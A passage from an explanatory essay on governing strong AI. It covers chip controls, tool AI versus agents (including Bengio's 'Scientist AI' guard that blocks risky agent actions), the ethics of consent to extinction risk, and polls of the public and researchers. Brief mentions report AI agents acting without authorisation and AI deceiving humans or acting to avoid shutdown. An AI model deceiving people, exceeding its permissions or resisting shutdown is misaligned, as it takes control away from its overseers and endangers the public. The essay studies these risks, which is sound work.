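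Those restrictions are meant to keep America ahead, and they may make a joint limit harder to reach. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. He was defending the policy, so he had an interest in saying this. But if China succeeds, American and allied governments will no longer be able to limit the world's supply by themselves, and any agreement will depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories. The best time for an agreement based on chips is therefore while the supply is still concentrated, although that is also when the country with the advantage has the least reason to share control of the supply.

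AI might also make inspection easier. Rendall and colleagues suggest, for example, that it could help governments monitor arms control agreements. But even with perfect inspection, controls on training couldn't recall a model whose weights are already public or limit how many jobs an employer gives to permitted models.

### Building tools in place of agents

People could also redirect development instead of stopping it. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would let companies build systems that are strong in one or two of these. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at one task and takes no action in the world. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. Strong AI that ran a company would have all three properties. Aguirre would make its developers strictly liable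 for any harm it did, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues make a more technical proposal, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to account for the data and estimate how likely each was. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with estimates of their uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own. Researchers could use it to plan experiments. It could also guard against less trustworthy AI agents by estimating the probability that an action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability was too high.

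A programmer could easily turn such a system into an agent, for example by asking it which action would earn the most money, having other software carry out the answer, and repeating the process. A ban on agents would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how they build it. The guard would also help less against gradual disempowerment than against a disaster, because replacing one clerk harms society so little that no sensible threshold would block it.

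People have long disputed whether tools could compete with agents. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents have two advantages. They don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and they can learn faster because they choose what to try next. Later events mostly support him. Rendall and colleagues describe coding agents as crucial to AI engineering, and the companies that know most about the risks of agents are still building them.

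Experiments on teams of people and machines also give some support to Branwen. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The teams tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the machine, but worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. If that pattern holds, tools that keep a person in charge will become less competitive as machines improve. But the teams did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, and few of the experiments lasted long enough for people to learn when to trust the machine.

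Tools do best where a task is narrow and mistakes are expensive. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, though it can't run a laboratory. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If it had to pay for all the damage such agents did, its customers might find tools cheaper. The kind of liability Aguirre proposes would therefore affect whether customers choose tools or agents, as well as compensating victims.

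Tools would not protect every worker. A company could replace a hundred kinds of specialist with a hundred narrow programs, none of which would count as strong AI. But as long as people had to set the tools' aims and act on their answers, those people could refuse, and so keep some of the leverage that strikers and soldiers have now. Work would be slower and prices higher, and rivalry between countries would make these drawbacks harder to accept.

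## Who may accept the risk for everyone?

A company that builds strong AI makes a choice for everyone on Earth, and so would governments that banned it. Even if the benefits are worth the danger, the developers may have no right to take that risk for people who never agreed to it.

### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi. A drawbridge ahead starts to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible family would refuse.

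Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when the paper was written. He thinks Altman had a stronger duty of restraint than the driver for three reasons. Nobody knew the chance that a new model would cause a catastrophe, far more was at stake, and the driver had at least asked his passengers. The higher stakes support his case less than he suggests, because a new model could also do far more good than saving five minutes. The last reason is the consent objection, that a few developers are exposing everyone to a danger most people have not accepted.

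Some people in the industry also think the danger is large. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss in an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The group that published the interview admits that its sample was not representative. But developers who believe such figures cannot say they didn't know they were putting others at risk.

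The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept, and has given his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have a 49% chance of surviving them all. The risks would not actually be independent, since developers would learn something about the next model from one that proved safe.

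The objection also applies to machines that are not hostile. Häggström argues that developers need democratic consent even if their plans succeed, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governing bodies the most responsible for addressing those risks.

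### What would count as consent?

Before an operation, a doctor explains the risks and the patient can refuse. Häggström accepts that this model does not work for a technology that affects everyone. If everyone had to consent, one person could block the technology, and under that rule few large projects in history would have gone ahead. Young children also can't give informed consent.

In his later reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people. But no institution could hold such a vote, and many people live under governments that would not let them vote freely. A majority could also force the risk on a minority that had good reasons to refuse.

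The decision rule matters because people accept different levels of risk. Suppose five people would accept risks of at most 0%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%, and strong AI carries a 5% risk. They would not build it if the decision had to be unanimous, or under majority rule, where they would vote three to two against. If any of them could build it alone, one of the two with the highest limits would probably do so. Today's situation is closest to this last case, because each leading developer can decide for itself.

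Elected governments could decide without any new institution. They already impose risks on citizens who object, for example by licensing nuclear power stations. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are, has only about 4% of the world's people, and people elsewhere cannot vote its government out. American voters also have to choose between candidates on dozens of issues at once. Häggström says real democratic consent would need elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. He saw neither condition being met when he wrote in August 2025.

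Consent to strong AI might also be impossible to withdraw. A patient can stop treatment, and voters can dismiss a government. If strong AI permanently took power away from people, the majority that had voted to build it could not reverse the decision, and neither could their descendants. John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. Someone who agrees with Mill could object to permanent disempowerment even after a unanimous vote.

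### Nobody agreed to delay either

People will also die while strong AI is delayed, and they have not agreed to the delay. If strong AI would cure their diseases, a government that banned it would be stopping others from helping them, not just failing to help, like a police officer who turns back an ambulance. By this reasoning, the lack of consent is an argument against banning strong AI as well as against building it.

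Old and sick people have the most to lose from delay. Suppose a launch has a 40% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person another 80 years, for an average of 48 years. A woman of 85 who can expect six more years would gain a great deal from the launch. A man of 20 who can expect 60 more years would do better to refuse, and he can wait for a safer machine, which she can't. If the matter went to a vote, the larger age group could impose either early death or a deadly gamble on the other.

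In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economics writer Nicholas Decker adds that people constantly put others at risk without asking. His examples are a driver, who may run somebody over, and a person with flu, who may infect whoever she talks to. Decker concludes that imposing a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself, so the argument has to be about numbers.

Decker is right that nobody could live by a rule against all such risks. But about 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one American in 8,500, and a 10% risk of death is about 850 times as large. Drivers also need a licence and insurance, and nearly everyone who faces the danger from cars benefits from road transport. A developer faces the same danger from its machine as everyone else, but it can expect a much larger share of the profits.

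The ambulance analogy is a better argument, but a police officer may still turn back an ambulance that can reach its patient only by driving through a crowd. People who want delay can say that disease would kill the patients, while a reckless launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived. This distinction between killing and failing to save is common in medicine and law, but someone who judges choices only by how many people live will reject it.

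Waiting is also easier to reverse than launching. People who delay for a year can launch the next year, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone or permanently takes away their power. That is a good reason for caution when nobody knows the risk. However, waiting is just as irreversible for the people who die during that year.

People who are not yet born cannot consent to either course. Some would never exist if there were a catastrophe, and others might suffer from diseases that an earlier launch would have cured. Every generation makes choices for the next, for instance by borrowing money or building cities. Later generations can usually repay the money or rebuild the cities, but they might be unable to take power back from machines.

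### What the public says

The most detailed poll on this question comes from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm Bryson Gillette between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The questions used the term "superhuman AI" for superintelligence.

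Sixty-four percent of respondents wanted no development of superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the breakdown: 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% wanted development only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Because the 64% combines both groups, it does not show majority support for a permanent ban. An AI company could use the same answers to say that 70% did not rule out superhuman AI.

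Respondents were more open to "expert-level AI", which is close to strong AI, than to superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% said expert-level AI should never be developed, and 40% wanted development halted until developers proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

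The public worries about more than hostile machines. Sixty-six percent agreed that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. For 65%, the chance that it might replace human decision-making was a good reason, and 65% also agreed that it was a good reason that AI might concentrate power in whoever created it. But 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it, so many people must have agreed with arguments on both sides.

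The institute's wording may have influenced the answers. Before the questions on superhuman AI, respondents read a fairly even-handed statement that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". But they also read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks, which might have alarmed them. The institute separately asked how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone could answer "very likely" and still be confident that companies would use proper safeguards.

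People also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Of all respondents, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. The institute also found more opposition among people who scored higher on its quiz about what AI can do. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so worried people may have scored higher partly because they were worried.

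Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) contains a clearer case of steering. The Bullfinch Group, which ran the poll for this campaign group on 6–11 September 2025, asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. 63% said yes and 17% said no. Almost any technology could be used dangerously, so 63% is surprisingly low.

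Pollsters with no policy to promote have also found that Americans are uneasy about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found more concern than excitement in a national poll released in March 2026. Both polls asked about everyday uses of AI, so they do not show what people think of strong AI.

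Polls about extinction give unstable results. In March 2025, 37% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned AI could end the human race. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov, in a survey for Yahoo News, that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. People who think extinction is likely would normally be concerned about it too, so it would be strange if they outnumbered those who are concerned. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but some of the gap probably comes from the wording.

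All of these polls are American, so none can show whether most of the world's people would consent. Respondents also did not have to choose between a pause and something they might lose because of it, such as a treatment for a sick parent.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys on researchers' views and has conducted four since 2016. The latest results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of the responses.

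In response to one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their average estimate was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to this question in the 2023 survey was 5% and the average was 16.2%. The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% could reflect only a modest share of respondents becoming more worried, because people like to answer in round numbers. The average rose by only about two points.

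Researchers also disagree widely about the risk. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put it at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Voters who wanted to give informed consent would have to decide which researchers to believe.

The survey question counts disempowerment as well as extinction, which makes it especially relevant to machines that are not hostile but also makes the answers hard to interpret. One researcher might answer 10% because she thinks machines could kill people, and another because he thinks people could end up living comfortably without power. The question also doesn't cover what risk would be acceptable, so a researcher who answered 10% might still think that developers should go ahead.

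Critics doubt that the researchers who replied are typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous round and AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have made the method seem less reliable than it is. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people optimistic about what the field can achieve. Those people might expect more good from AI, more harm, or both.

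The answer can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a similar question, with a median between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

Small changes in a question can matter as much. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2098. Because their dates for such similar events are 56 years apart, the field's estimates of extinction also deserve caution.

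More recent research suggests that worry has turned into support for restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is still an opinion about what ought to happen, and researchers have no more authority than anyone else to accept a risk for other people.

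### Do people disagree about facts or values?

If people disagreed only about facts, better evidence might eventually bring them together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this in *Why They Disagree*, using episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast from 2018 to March 2026.

They had two language models break each guest's arguments into premises, and a third model combine the results. The premises were facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, or values. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other, and looked for the root disagreements, those that did not depend on any other. The table shows the results for existential risk, jobs and human relationships.

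| Kind of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Present or past facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about what will happen. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that good systems can contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

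Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts or the public. They also leave many of their values unsaid, since someone who thinks extinction is terrible seldom needs to explain why. The models inferred premises that guests left unstated, including more than 40% of all premises about values, and may have missed others. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this check did not test how well the models classified disagreements. Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

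The existential-risk figures may have little relevance to machines that are not hostile. The pessimists' leading argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and nearly everyone agrees that this would be bad. People disagree much more about whether a comfortable life without power would be a catastrophe. The debate about relationships is probably a better comparison. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepted evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, but still thought real human company was better. However, the part of the study on relationships was small, and its larger share of disagreements about values could be due to chance.

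Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort experts by what they predict. Believers in the "dominance" doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to control it and overpower its rivals. Believers in "extinction" expect people to lose control of it and then die out or be permanently disempowered. Believers in "replacement" expect machines to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and political order. ("Replacement" here means the automation of work, not succession.)

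The four authors collected public statements and grouped them, so they cannot say how many experts hold each view. They admit that many experts fit more than one group. Dario Amodei, for example, wants democracies to stay ahead in AI but has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%. The authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI company. They conclude by calling for international coordination, which does not follow from a classification of other people's opinions.

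Their categories also separate arguments that belong together. A gradual handover of power to machines falls under extinction, but the intelligence curse falls under replacement. And because the categories sort people by what they predict, they have no separate category for successionists, who can accept the extinction doctrine's forecast and welcome it.

Amadori and colleagues want governments to act before experts agree, because it may be too late by the time they do. Someone could accept all their forecasts and still oppose acting early, because she gives more weight to the people who would die while everyone waited.
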